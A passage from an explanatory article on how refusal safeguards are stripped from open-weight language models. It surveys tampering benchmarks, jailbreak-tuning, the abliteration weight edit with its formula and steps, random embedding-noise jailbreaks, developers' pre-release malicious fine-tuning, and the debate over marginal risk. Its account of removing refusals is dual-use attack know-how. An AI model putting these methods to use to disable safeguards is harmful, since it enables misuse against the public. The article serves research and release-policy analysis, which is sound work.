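They don't regard 10,000 steps alone as a strong barrier, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous text may be harder to obtain than this fairly harmless substitute. But a single group that collects the data could publish the resulting model for everyone else.

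The filtered models also come close to the control that tests of RR have lacked, a model that never learned the content. Attacks on their internal activations were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not when the researchers hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack had taught the models to guess better, in which case an attack can appear to recover a capability that the model doesn't have.

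Filtering training data is well suited to removing precise knowledge that appears in few documents. It is much less promising against insults, simple fraud or a general willingness to comply with harmful requests, because these don't depend on rare facts. In earlier work, models trained on data filtered for toxic content were sometimes easier to jailbreak.

### Tampering across 21 models

Most of this evidence comes from a few models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights against nine attacks. They searched over 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, so that one badly chosen setting wouldn't make a defence look strong. StrongREJECT scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. They also limited the drop in the model's score on a knowledge test to 10%. Without this limit, a search for harmful answers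 can ruin the model, as happened with one version of Qwen3 8B, which fell from 59% to 18% on the test.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The most effective attack on 14 of them was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples combined with a jailbreak prompt. Its average harmfulness score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning of all weights and 0.81 for fine-tuning with adapters.

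The embedding-space attack, which Hossain and colleagues take from Schwinn and Geisler, had a comparatively mild effect on models with seven or eight billion weights. This need not contradict the 100% success rate from July 2024, because StrongREJECT measures how specific and convincing an answer is, while the earlier figure is the share of requests for which at least one of 20 outputs succeeded. The newer result suggests that an attacker who wants useful answers would do better to fine-tune the model.

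Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, including RR, LAT and the triplet defence by Simko and colleagues. After malicious tampering, these three defended models refused about 9% to 13% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Refusal rates could understate RR's protection, since it tends to produce nonsense instead of refusing, but the harmfulness scores showed no clear benefit either. The triplet defence reduced harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, but after malicious tampering its average was 0.85, the same as the undefended model's.

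Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion version. Stephen Casper co-wrote all three tampering studies, and the first two relied on the WMDP biology texts and questions, so they are not fully independent.

### Attacks without gradients

An attacker may not need to compute gradients. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested TAR and SEAM, two defences built to withstand fine-tuning. SEAM trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general abilities. Their main attack, abliteration, edits the weights so that the model can no longer use the internal direction associated with refusal.

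The attacker runs the model on harmful and harmless requests, averages the activations for each group and takes the difference. Scaled to length 1, this is the refusal direction r. The attacker then replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W(I − α r rᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 1, the new matrix ignores whatever part of its input lies along r. If r is (1, 0) and the input is (3, 4), W′ treats it as (0, 4). The edit is permanent and requires no examples of harmful answers.

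The table gives the ASR in per cent on Llama 3.1 8B, without an attack and after abliteration.

| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

The paper's abstract describes a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, but TAR started at 29% on HarmBench. Another table in the paper lists TAR at 77% on HarmBench after what appears to be the same attack, so it is unclear how well TAR resists the attack on that benchmark.

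These figures count a request as broken if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. A single version chosen at random succeeded on only 4% to 5% of requests against SEAM. But ten versions that the researchers selected on separate requests reached 70% to 96%, so an attacker can do most of the searching once and reuse the result. The defences were designed to resist an attacker who retrains the model, and a simpler edit got around them. When Kuo and colleagues included abliteration in the training of a small Gemma model, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 49%.

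They did not test circuit breakers. In the original evaluation of RR, the RepE attack, which also manipulates a direction linked to refusal, succeeded on only 8.7% of requests to Llama 3. RR might resist abliteration better than SEAM does, because it disrupts harmful answers as well as training the model to refuse, but this resistance would not protect it from fine-tuning.

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, October 2026) reported an attack that adds random noise to the embeddings of a harmful request and tries again with new noise if the model doesn't comply. The attack succeeded on all 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, for each of six models. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers read every answer it marked as unsafe.

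On Llama 3.1 8B, twenty attempts without noise reached only 8%, so noise raised the success rate much more than repeated sampling did. The soft-prompt attack used for comparison reached 58%, but that comparison is weak. On Mistral 7B, the soft-prompt attack succeeded on 70% of requests, although the model complied with 99% without any attack. An attack that makes a model less compliant probably isn't working properly, and Schwinn and Geisler had reached 100% on a Mistral 7B model.

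The perfect score also needs qualification. Two of the six models complied with 97% and 99% of requests without any attack. Against a small Qwen model, noise needed up to 160 attempts on some requests, while the competing attacks got 20 each. Within 20 attempts, noise succeeded on 93% of requests, slightly fewer than the soft prompts' 95%. Dubey and colleagues say more runs did not help the other attacks.

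They tested no circuit-breaker models, so it is unknown whether random noise gets past RR. Their result still matters for open weights because it lowers the skill needed for an attack. The attacker only has to change the input vectors and keep trying.

### How developers test models before release

If an attacker can remove refusals this easily, testing whether the released model refuses shows little about the harm it could enable. Some developers therefore remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models. In a method called malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI removed refusals and also trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and cybersecurity. The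 biology training used tasks related to creating threats and gave the model web access, and the cybersecurity training used hacking challenges.

The resulting model performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" capability level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model had not reached the "High" level.

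Circuit breakers would hardly affect the outcome of such a test, because the tester tries to defeat them. As with every adaptive evaluation, a better attack may extract more than the tester did. OpenAI used its own training methods and expertise, which few attackers can match, but people can keep working on a released model for years.

This kind of testing has not been routine. Meta reportedly did no tampering tests before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3, according to Che and colleagues. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release, though the paper first circulated in 2025 and developers may have published results for other models since. It also warns that tests have concentrated on fine-tuning and should cover the other ways to modify a model.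 It estimates that even when a defence withstands thousands of steps, an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models. It says that many users will probably lack the skill or motivation to remove them, and that the main concern is determined attackers. It adds that open models may help attackers find flaws in similar closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for worst-case assessments under malicious fine-tuning, and reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other teams test them.

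The framework by Tse and colleagues, from November 2026, turns this into a release procedure. Developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, and set lower capability limits than for a hosted model. If the risk remains acceptable after tampering, they can release the model in full. If the risk is higher but tolerable, they should release it first to vetted researchers or offer it only through their own servers. If the risk is unacceptable, they should suspend the release.

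Z.AI gives its own GLM-5.3 as an example of a gradual release. Security partners tested the model under controlled conditions, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This is Z.AI's account of its own conduct, and it doesn't mention malicious fine-tuning. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but its protection ends when the weights are published.

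### Benefits of open weights and marginal risk

Open weights also have considerable benefits, so these attacks alone don't settle whether a developer should release a model. Hospitals, companies and security teams can run models on their own machines, including on confidential data. Developers can adapt a model to languages that large providers neglect, and smaller companies can compete without training a model from scratch. Tse and colleagues also emphasise that outside researchers can check a developer's claims. Schwinn and Geisler could correct the robustness figures for RR because Zou and colleagues had released the weights, but outsiders could not run the same attack on the unreleased Cygnet.

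Many defenders of open release argue that models should be judged by marginal risk, meaning how much more harm they make possible beyond what existing tools allow. By this standard, a model that complies with dangerous requests adds little risk if an equally capable model without safeguards is already available. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level.

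*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a related argument against restricting open weights. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards of closed models when their providers offer it as a service, and restricting downloads would not prevent this. The paper cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's interface.

The example shows that closed models also need protection against fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of release are equally risky. The provider of a closed model can inspect the training data, stop offering the service or close a customer's account. It can do none of these things for a model that has been downloaded.

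Marginal risk is also hard to measure. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. The result also depends on the date, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases could each add a small, apparently acceptable risk and together enable something nobody would have approved in one step. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend, and to test most intensively when an open model would exceed the best closed ones. In that case no equivalent tool exists yet, and the developer can't rely on refusals to stop attackers from using the new capability.
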